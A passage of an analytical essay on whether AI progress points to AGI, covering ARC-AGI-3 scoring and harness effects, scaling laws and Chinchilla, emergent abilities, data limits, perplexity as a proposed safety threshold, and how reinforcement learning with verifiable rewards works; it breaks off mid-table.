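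ARC Prize scores a level by dividing the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the AI took, then squaring the result. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who finished that level. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% of the credit, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Using fewer actions than the baseline earns a limited bonus, which can't make up for unfinished levels. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An agent that matches the baseline on levels one to three, takes twice as many actions on level four and fails level five scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%.

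When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, from Opus 4.6. (ARC Prize (2026) gave 0.26% for frontier AI on its launch page, but the paper's April revision has the higher figure.) An agent that finishes only the introductory level of a five-level game, at human speed, scores 6.7% on that game. If it did this in one game out of 13 and achieved nothing in the others, it would score about 0.50% overall. The result was strong evidence that the models available then could not learn these games as people do with the interface ARC Prize gave them. But it was not evidence that such models never could, or even that the same models couldn't with better software around them.

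The interface greatly affected the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on the official test. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and, once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with "compaction", in which the system summarises a long conversation before continuing. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its explanation is plausible, because a player that keeps forgetting what it has worked out will learn slowly.

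Astra arrived in September, and ARC Prize tested it in two ways. Its Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran each harness at six settings for how much the model reasons:

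| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost ($ thousand) | Adapter cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |

The 62.7% score comes from the minimal interface, so it is the one to compare with 0.50% in March or with Sol's 7.8%. It shows that performance improved greatly within six months and that better memory software supplied by the developer cannot explain the improvement. It doesn't show what caused the improvement, because OpenAI could have changed the pretraining, the reinforcement learning and much else between one model and the next. Supporters of several different routes can therefore claim the result. The score also doesn't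 show how Astra fell short. An agent would score about 63% if it finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, and about 67% if it matched people on four levels of a five-level game and failed the last.

The 99.9% shows that Astra with OpenAI's memory features could learn almost all of the 55 games as efficiently as the human baseline. It can't show how much better Astra is than Sol, because Sol's 7.8%, which many reports compare it with, came from the other harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this comparison too. Astra's weights were the same in both tests, so its extra 37 points came mostly from the harness and partly from the different effort settings. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra still scored 96.7%. But the memory features alone are not enough, since Sol had scored only 38.3% with them,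 although that was on the public games. The case is good evidence that extending a model can matter as much as improving it, and that the two can depend on each other.

Smaller differences in the table deserve less confidence because ARC Prize bases each result on a single run. The gap between 99.9% and 98.4% may be noise, and so may the odd result that Astra did better on the Standard harness with no extra reasoning than with a little. The published costs, spread over 55 games, come to about $475 a game for the 62.7% run and about $342 for the 99.9% run, compared with roughly $13 for each game a human tester attempted, before bonuses. Every run in the table exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

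What the games measure is still disputed. ARC Prize intended them to test reasoning more than perception, yet *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) contends in its subtitle that "perception, not planning" governs results. The Duke result counts against this for leading models, since Opus 4.6 could evidently read the grid well enough to win once it had a suitable strategy. A more basic limitation is that the efficiency measure counts moves in the game and ignores calculation between them, so a system that considers a thousand plans before making one good move looks as efficient as a person who saw the answer at once. With the adapter, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, which shows that it needs little experience of a game but not that it needs little calculation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that the model was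 "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", which is a claim about performance on the benchmark only.

Because the games are secret, Astra probably had not memorised them, but it could still have been trained on imitations. One way to look for overfitting is to compare public with semi-private scores, but ARC Prize's documents conflict on which games are harder. The paper describes the public games as materially easier than the semi-private ones, while the testing policy describes them as harder. Until this is settled, it is difficult to know what gap to expect from a system that has not overfit. Outside researchers cannot easily settle it, because ARC Prize does not release the non-public games for general academic use. *Schema* (2026), which tests a different approach to learning unknown environments, had to use the 25 public games for this reason. ARC Prize's tests are independent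 of OpenAI in that ARC Prize ran them, but it accepts donations from AI companies, and nobody else can repeat the tests in full.

### How far a trend can reach

ARC Prize's scores are percentages, so their curve must flatten by 100 even if the underlying ability keeps growing, and extending a line through past scores can therefore mislead. With quantities that have no fixed maximum, people may instead assume that growth will continue because they see no sign of an end in the data.

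Suppose some measure of ability starts at 1 and doubles every year. After *t* years an exponential curve gives 2ᵗ. An S-shaped (logistic) curve that starts at the same point and at almost the same rate, but has a ceiling *K*, gives

> *y*(*t*) = *K* / [1 + (*K* − 1) × 2⁻ᵗ]

The table compares the exponential with two such curves, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and one with a ceiling of 10,000.

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
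|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

If each measurement could be wrong by 10%, six years of data would not be enough to tell these curves apart. The choice of curve would hardly affect a forecast for year 7, when the highest gives 128 and the lowest 114, but by year 14 they differ by a factor of 17. If AGI required a score of 5,000, the fit to the first six years would barely help predict whether it would ever arrive, because the exponential reaches that score soon after year 12, the middle curve reaches it after year 13, and the lowest never does.

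No exponential continues forever, but that doesn't establish whether the ceiling is 1,000, 10,000 or ten million. Anyone who forecasts well beyond the data, whether sceptic or optimist, needs independent evidence about the ceiling, such as the remaining supply of training text or electricity, and should say how many further doublings the forecast requires. The same applies to the widely cited trend in time horizons, the length of task that agents can complete.

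### Proofs that a route cannot work

Some sceptics argue that a given method cannot reach AGI, or that AGI is impossible to recognise. A proof of either claim doesn't need a private test set, but its assumptions need as much scrutiny as the conditions of an experiment.

The best-known example is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024). They imagine an engineer who can sample human behaviour without error and use any learning method. The argument then goes like this:

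1. The engineer's task is to find a program, below a certain size, that responds to situations as a person might, at least slightly more often than chance.
2. An efficient method that succeeded at this for any source of behaviour could also be used to solve a problem that mathematicians have proved to be NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of famously difficult problems.
3. Computer scientists widely believe, though they have not proved, that no efficient method exists for such problems.
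4. So no efficient method can reliably produce humanlike intelligence by learning from data.

The conclusion depends heavily on "any source of behaviour" in step 2. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy objects that van Rooij and colleagues have not justified this assumption about the data. Human behaviour is one highly structured source, and it may be much easier to learn than the worst case. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would need to define "humanlike" precisely and account for the built-in tendencies of actual learning systems to find some patterns more readily than others.

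The objection seems decisive against the proof as a claim about real AI projects. If worst-case hardness were enough to make a task unlearnable in practice, it would be hard to explain how networks learn to recognise faces or translate French, since unrestricted versions of those tasks also include impossibly difficult cases. But the objection does not show that learning from human data will lead to AGI. Evidence on that question has to come from experiments.

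Majumdar reaches different negative conclusions, including that an arbitrarily small change in the mixture of tasks can make a system stop being an AGI. This is true if the definition has a sharp pass mark. Suppose an AGI must succeed at 95% of tasks and a system succeeds at exactly 95%. Moving a thousandth of the probability from tasks it passes to tasks it fails means it no longer qualifies. Yet the system is hardly any worse, because if performance is scored from 0 to 1, that move lowers the average by at most a thousandth. The average can fall further if a "small" change means replacing the tasks with similar ones, because a model may solve a problem but fail when someone rewords it. How often that happens has to be measured for the model in question.

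Majumdar also concludes that no computable procedure for certifying AGI can be both sound, never approving a system that isn't AGI, and complete, never missing one that is. The argument draws on Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. Because the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program, engineers can still prove useful facts about individual programs, and testers can collect statistical evidence. If a system passes all 300 tasks drawn at random from a stated distribution, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate on that distribution is below about 1%. That falls short of certification and doesn't show how the system would do on other kinds of task, but decisions about aircraft and medicines rest on the same general sort of evidence.

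Majumdar's argument therefore doesn't imply that AGI is impossible to build, but it raises a difficulty for any plan in which a system repeatedly rewrites itself and relies on its own guarantee that each version is still generally intelligent. Its most useful consequence is that an ordinary claim such as "this system is an AGI" can't be tested until someone specifies a list of tasks and a budget.

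### What would settle the dispute over scaling?

In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues treat whether scaling is sufficient as the central disagreement. They would look at whether training runs costing $10 billion or more improve performance on novel tasks, causal inference and long problems. Gains on all three would strengthen the case for scaling, while gains mainly on familiar kinds of test would strengthen the case that an idea is missing. They also propose reconsidering long timelines if AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or substantially automate more than half of AI research. People who expect AGI soon should likewise be willing to reconsider if, for example, two successive generations of much larger models show no gain on new private tasks.

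The triggers could show that AGI is closer without showing that scaling was the reason. An agent might complete a month-long project because of its model's size, its reinforcement learning or its harness. To isolate the effect of pretraining, a laboratory would have to train a small and a large model by the same recipe, give both the same later training and memory features, and test them on tasks written afterwards by outsiders. Sarma and colleagues recommend that funders support evaluation outside the leading laboratories and test sets under strict access controls, partly because popular benchmarks often saturate within two years.

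Controlled comparisons are expensive for the largest models. A company that spends $10 billion on a training run is unlikely to spend billions more on a control run that changes only one ingredient. Researchers can run these comparisons on small models, where each costs thousands or millions of dollars, but then they have to assume that the result still holds at a thousand times the size. The clearest evidence about what causes progress will therefore tend to come from models far smaller than those in dispute, since results from the largest models will usually reflect several causes at once.

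## Are larger models enough?

People who think that larger models are enough usually reason in five steps, and the evidence weakens from each step to the next.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Bigger models, trained on more text with more compute, predict text better. | Measured many times |
| 2. This will remain true at sizes nobody has yet trained. | Extrapolated |
| 3. A model that predicts text better can do more things. | Measured as a broad tendency, but particular abilities are hard to forecast |
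| 4. The new abilities carry over to unfamiliar problems. | Measured on some tests, disputed in general |
| 5. With enough improvement, the result is AGI. | Not measured |

Step 3 has an intuitive basis. If a text contains a long division with the answer at the end, a model can predict the answer more reliably by doing the division than by guessing. But a model can also lower its error by learning which phrases tend to follow which, so lower error does not prove that it has learned to divide.

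### The history of the scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error, or loss, to its size, data and compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Doubling the number of parameters, with ample data, lowered the loss by about 5%. Using ten times the compute, allocated optimally, lowered it by about 11%. A model's shape had little effect. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends ending, but noted that they must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

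They advised developers with more compute to use most of it to make models larger, even though loss in their formulas fell faster with extra data than with extra parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute seemed to do best with a very large model and fairly little text. Developers followed the advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

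In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and reached a different conclusion. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.5 times bigger and used 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann's team would have increased both by about 3.2 times. Hoffmann's team attributed much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Developers normally lower it gradually so that the model settles by the end of training. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all its models and took its measurements for shorter training partway through longer runs, before the models had settled. This made short training look worse than it was and distorted the estimated balance between size and data. Many of the Kaplan team's models were also very small.

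To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and scored over 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects. This result is a good reason not to equate scaling with making models larger.

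### What the formula predicts

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

> *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

- *L* is the predicted loss per token at the end of pretraining.
- *E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next.
- *N* is the number of parameters, and *A*/*N*^α is the extra error due to the model's limited size.
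- *D* is the number of training tokens, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra error due to limited training on limited data.
- *A* and *B* set how large the two extra errors are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink.

The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters (*N*) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (*D*), which gives a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. The table shows the effect of repeatedly multiplying both *N* and *D* by ten. Since compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, each row takes a hundred times as much compute as the one before.

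| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Error from size | Error from data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 1.72 |

The first step lowers the loss by only 6%, but it halves the part above *E*, which is the only part that training can reduce. Small differences in loss can also accompany noticeable differences in ability. The same formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, about 0.06 higher than Chinchilla's, and that gap accompanied the 7-point difference on MMLU.

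The formula's constants are doubtful. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of points on a published graph, and found that the formula fitted them badly. This was partly because the original paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. Stopping early also explained why the paper's margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

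Besiroglu and colleagues estimated new constants: *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these, the first tenfold step lowers the loss from about 1.97 to 1.89. The new *E* is slightly higher than the loss of 1.81 that the old formula predicted for the 700-billion-parameter model, so on the new estimate no model of any size could reach that loss on this data. The difference is well within the margin of error, but it shows how hard it is to estimate *E* from runs with losses this far above it.

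The re-estimate supports the practical advice. The new constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches what DeepMind used, whereas the old ones implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows why this ratio stays nearly constant as compute budgets grow. The best ratio is proportional to compute raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β), which is close to zero because α and β are almost equal.

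*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it. When fitted only to runs that used less compute, the formula predicted the larger runs less accurately, and the errors grew as the gap in compute widened. Two of the methods Hoffmann and colleagues used also give very different recommendations for large models. For 10 trillion parameters, one recommends 292 trillion tokens and the other about 1,426 trillion. In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws among the forecasting inputs with a genuine predictive signal. That seems fair for the next model or two, but the fits give much less support to forecasts across a millionfold increase in compute.

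### Which abilities appear, and when

The formula predicts only the average loss and has no term for performance on particular tasks such as arithmetic or planning. The average loss can fall without any improvement on a rare but important kind of problem, as in the first section's example of routine and rare tokens.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) drew attention to abilities that seem to appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted it. For example, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition, but accuracy rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. This made forecasting difficult, because an ability that every existing model lacks might appear in the next one or never.

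Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right independently with probability *p*, it passes with probability *p*¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
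| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady progress in the left-hand column looks like a sudden jump in the right-hand column. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers to give partial credit, the curves became much smoother.

This largely explains why abilities seem to jump suddenly, but it doesn't make them easy to predict. A user who needs a correct sum has no use for one that is 80% correct, so the jump in usefulness is real. To forecast it, someone has to find a score that rises smoothly and know how high it must go before the model is useful. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this point in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, in 2024 and added that such a score is especially hard to find for tasks that combine several skills.

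Attempts to predict larger models' performance have had mixed success. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and also predicted its pass rate on a set of coding problems. However, on a test called hindsight neglect, earlier models had got worse as they grew, and GPT-4 abruptly reversed the trend. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found that models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on a range of tasks if they had the same data and design. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold. These findings support step 3, but researchers could locate the thresholds only after models had crossed them.

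Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) are more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They reanalysed published results and found that task performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly minor changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the trend. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that the next model will have a lower loss and will probably do better on most tests, without knowing whether it will acquire the specific ability that a given claim about AGI depends on.

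### Running short of text

The scaling formula assumes a supply of fresh data, because Hoffmann's team trained on most of its text no more than about once. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimate the usable stock of public human-written text at roughly 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If past trends continued, developers would use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

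The central estimate of available text, 300 trillion tokens, is close to the 292 trillion that one of Hoffmann's methods recommends for a model with 10 trillion parameters. Training such a model would take about 30,000 times Chinchilla's compute, so on this estimate a developer who followed that method would not run out of text before reaching that scale. Many developers use much more text per parameter. A small model costs less to run, so training one far beyond the recommended ratio can save money overall. According to AI Snake Oil, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the version with 8 billion parameters.

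Developers can also reuse text, which postpones the limit but doesn't remove it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes over the same data work almost as well as new data, after which the benefit fades. If four passes are treated as four times the data, developers could also use four times the parameters, and so sixteen times the compute.

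YouTube holds 150 billion minutes of video, but much of it contains little speech, and the newsletter AI Snake Oil estimated in 2024 that transcripts would yield far fewer than the 15 trillion tokens Meta was already using. The newsletter also doubted that model-generated text could replace human writing in bulk, because developers mostly used it to fill specific gaps, such as those in mathematics or rare languages. Self-play had produced unlimited useful data for Go, but Go is a closed world in which a program can determine who won.

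Later evidence is more favourable to synthetic data, within limits. In its 2025 report on the model Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI says that training with ten passes over encyclopaedia text gave 23.8% accuracy on a test of factual questions, while one pass over ten reworded versions gave 28.9%. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that a mixture of one-third reworded text and two-thirds ordinary web text could reach the same loss as web text alone five to ten times faster with large data budgets. Reworded text alone was no faster than web text, and artificial textbooks alone did worse in many fields.

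Rewording existing text lets a model learn more from it, but doesn't add facts or observations that nobody wrote down. When answers can be checked, a model can generate and verify new solutions, but that ability comes largely from reinforcement learning, which is a different route. The shortage of text is a serious constraint on scaling by adding more data, though forecasts of when it will start to limit developers depend heavily on how much they can gain from improving data quality.

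### Rising scores without larger models

Progress has continued, at least on tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from dozens of benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models take every test, so Epoch cannot simply average the scores. It fits a statistical model instead, in which every AI model *m* has a capability *C*ₘ and every benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D*_b and a slope *s*_b:

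> expected score = 1 / [1 + e^(−*s*_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b))]

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Models that took both an easy and a hard test make it possible to put the two on the same scale and compare systems released years apart. The units are arbitrary because Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capable than 130. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before.

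The index measures what finished systems can do but does not identify what caused their gains. Epoch's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less total compute than GPT-4.5, because it had found that extra post-training on a smaller model brought larger gains than another huge pretraining run. OpenAI has not published the figures. If the estimate is right, the index rose substantially between the two models while training compute fell, and the whole rise in scores over time could not be credited to larger models.

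### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI has since published evidence that separates pretraining from everything that follows. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post of 22 November 2026, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes that developers compare models by perplexity. If *L* is the average loss, then

> perplexity = e^*L*

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss used in the scaling laws. Pachocki reports this loss for a private test set and matches it with abilities. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms.

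| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but expected to be transformative |

All these numbers are far below Chinchilla's 1.94, and even below the supposed floor of 1.69. This does not refute the scaling formula, because code is more predictable than ordinary prose, and the test set is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

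Eight days later, on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman applied the idea to policy in an OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. The essay calls for evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and for proof of adequate safeguards before developers cross each capability threshold. It describes perplexity as "our closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes using it alongside other evaluations to set the thresholds. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Amodei, who wants legal limits, welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

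Perplexity has several advantages. It has distinguished between models from GPT-2 onwards, whereas benchmarks no longer can once models get nearly everything right. Developers can measure it before any post-training. It also improves with better methods, which a limit on compute would miss, and not only with more hardware.

Perplexity is much weaker as a measure of intelligence, partly because, as Pachocki himself says, step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but leaves its perplexity unchanged. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that the base models behind GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's own graph, although almost three years separate them. GPT-4.5, which was larger, was an exception. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and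 the shift to reasoning models. Perplexity would have changed little over that period, while the capabilities index rose quickly.

Comparisons between companies are also difficult, partly because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same overall probability to a 1,000-byte file, for a total loss of 200. A model that splits the file into 250 tokens has a loss of 0.80 per token, while one that splits it into 200 has a loss of 1.00. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested dividing by bytes instead, which would give both models 0.20. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base with OpenAI's models directly because it uses the same tokens and had access to OpenAI's test set. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most other developers cannot make this comparison, and a test made of OpenAI's code would in any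 case favour models trained on similar code.

Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either. Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76. If the lowest possible loss is 0.60, the model has removed about half of its avoidable error; if it is zero, only 16%. Pachocki expects smaller gains near the minimum to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. That may be true, but it makes the measure hard to disprove, since a slowing curve would be compatible with accelerating ability. He also matched the abilities to the loss levels afterwards, and says nobody could have known beforehand which ability would appear at which level. Mowshowitz accepts the account of the mathematical results but doubts that the lower perplexity necessarily caused them, because so much else was improving at the same time.

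A perplexity limit would also give developers a reason to score badly. To stay within it, a company could leave the kind of code used in the test out of its training data, which would hardly weaken the model at anything else. An independent body could reduce this risk by choosing secret and varied texts, but outsiders currently cannot check OpenAI's figures. Perplexity is probably most useful for tracking successive base models from one developer and poorly suited to be the main threshold in a safety agreement.

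### More scale or new ideas?

The graph is relevant to an argument made by Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he said that pretraining as developers knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Companies liked scaling because it was a fairly safe way to turn money into better models. He believed that a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, so the field was returning to an age of research, this time with very large computers. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people and need vastly more examples to learn.

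Events since then have partly contradicted Sutskever. Mowshowitz reads the OpenAI graph as showing that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and made a huge leap by GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks possible but unlikely. If the improvement is real, pretraining was not exhausted in 2025. But Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI automation. Sutskever could reasonably reply that this is what an age of research with large computers looks like. The published figures do not separate the effect of new ideas from that of extra compute.

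Amodei draws the opposite lesson from the same history. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he said he still believed the "big blob of compute" hypothesis he had written down in 2017. According to this hypothesis, clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic ingredients, including raw compute, the quantity and breadth of data, training time, and an objective that keeps rewarding improvement. He regards reinforcement learning as another case of this pattern. His position is therefore broader than the claim that larger models are enough, and a shortage of web text would not refute it. It is also harder to test, because almost any successful change to training could count as improving one of the ingredients.

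AI Snake Oil stated the sceptics' case most bluntly, seeing "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". Its main argument was that scaling laws concern perplexity, while users care about new abilities, and no law guarantees that those will keep appearing. If models learn only the kinds of task present in their training data, more data will eventually stop helping because it will contain no new kinds. The newsletter cited processor clock speeds and airliner speeds as trends that ended without warning, once further increases were no longer worthwhile.

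Some of the evidence behind this is now outdated. In 2024 models did poorly on tests of learning unfamiliar tasks, and the newsletter said scaling might already be over. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and the later fall in perplexity count against both points. But neither came from scale alone, so the newsletter's central claim about scale alone still stands. That claim has become harder to test because leading developers no longer rely on size by itself.

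OpenAI could provide better evidence than any of these arguments. It already has base models with log-perplexities from about 0.99 down to 0.76, so it could run the controlled comparison from the previous section without training new ones. A large, steady advantage for the later models on unfamiliar tasks would considerably strengthen step 4 of the scaling case, while a small one would suggest that most of the recent progress came from what developers do after pretraining.

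## Does reinforcement learning close the gap?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) accounts for much of models' recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, according to Transformer. People who see it as a route to AGI expect models to learn to reason by practising on problems with checkable answers, and expect that reasoning to carry over to other work. Researchers disagree about both expectations.

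### Learning from one problem

How many whole numbers from 1 to 99 are divisible by 3 or by 5? There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, but adding them counts the 6 multiples of 15 twice, so the answer is 46. RLVR on this problem works as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
2. A program compares each final answer with 46. Two match and get a reward of 1. The other six get 0, including four that say 52 because they forgot to subtract.
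3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's. In a common version called GRPO, an attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the correct solutions become slightly more likely and those in the wrong ones slightly less likely.

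Training repeats this on a large scale. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 512 problems per training step and 16 attempts at each, or about 1.6 million attempts over 200 steps.

The check covers only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets as much credit as a sound derivation. If only one of the eight attempts were correct, its advantage would rise to 2.65. The model learns nothing from a group with no correct attempt, and Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this tends to happen on the hardest problems, which contain what the model most needs to learn.

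### Spending more on each answer

A model can use more inference compute by reasoning for longer, which RLVR itself encourages. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on maths problems, and its average response to competition questions grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,504.

Another way is to make many attempts. A model that solves a problem 25% of the time has a 90% chance of producing at least one correct answer in eight tries, but someone still has to identify it. For code or formal proofs, a program can test every attempt and keep one that passes. Without such a check, a common fallback is to choose the most frequent answer, which in the example above would be 52. More attempts would only make that wrong answer more likely to be chosen. Repeated sampling therefore helps most on the same kinds of task as RLVR.

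### New ability or greater reliability?

A model that goes from solving a problem 5% of the time to 80% has become much more useful, but it could already solve the problem. To separate reliability from new ability, researchers use pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* are correct, the estimate is

> pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

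where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With two correct attempts out of eight, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reasoned that if RLVR creates new ability, a trained model should solve problems that its starting model cannot solve even with many attempts. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, coding and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In a controlled experiment, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 maths problems and tested it on 821 others:

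| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
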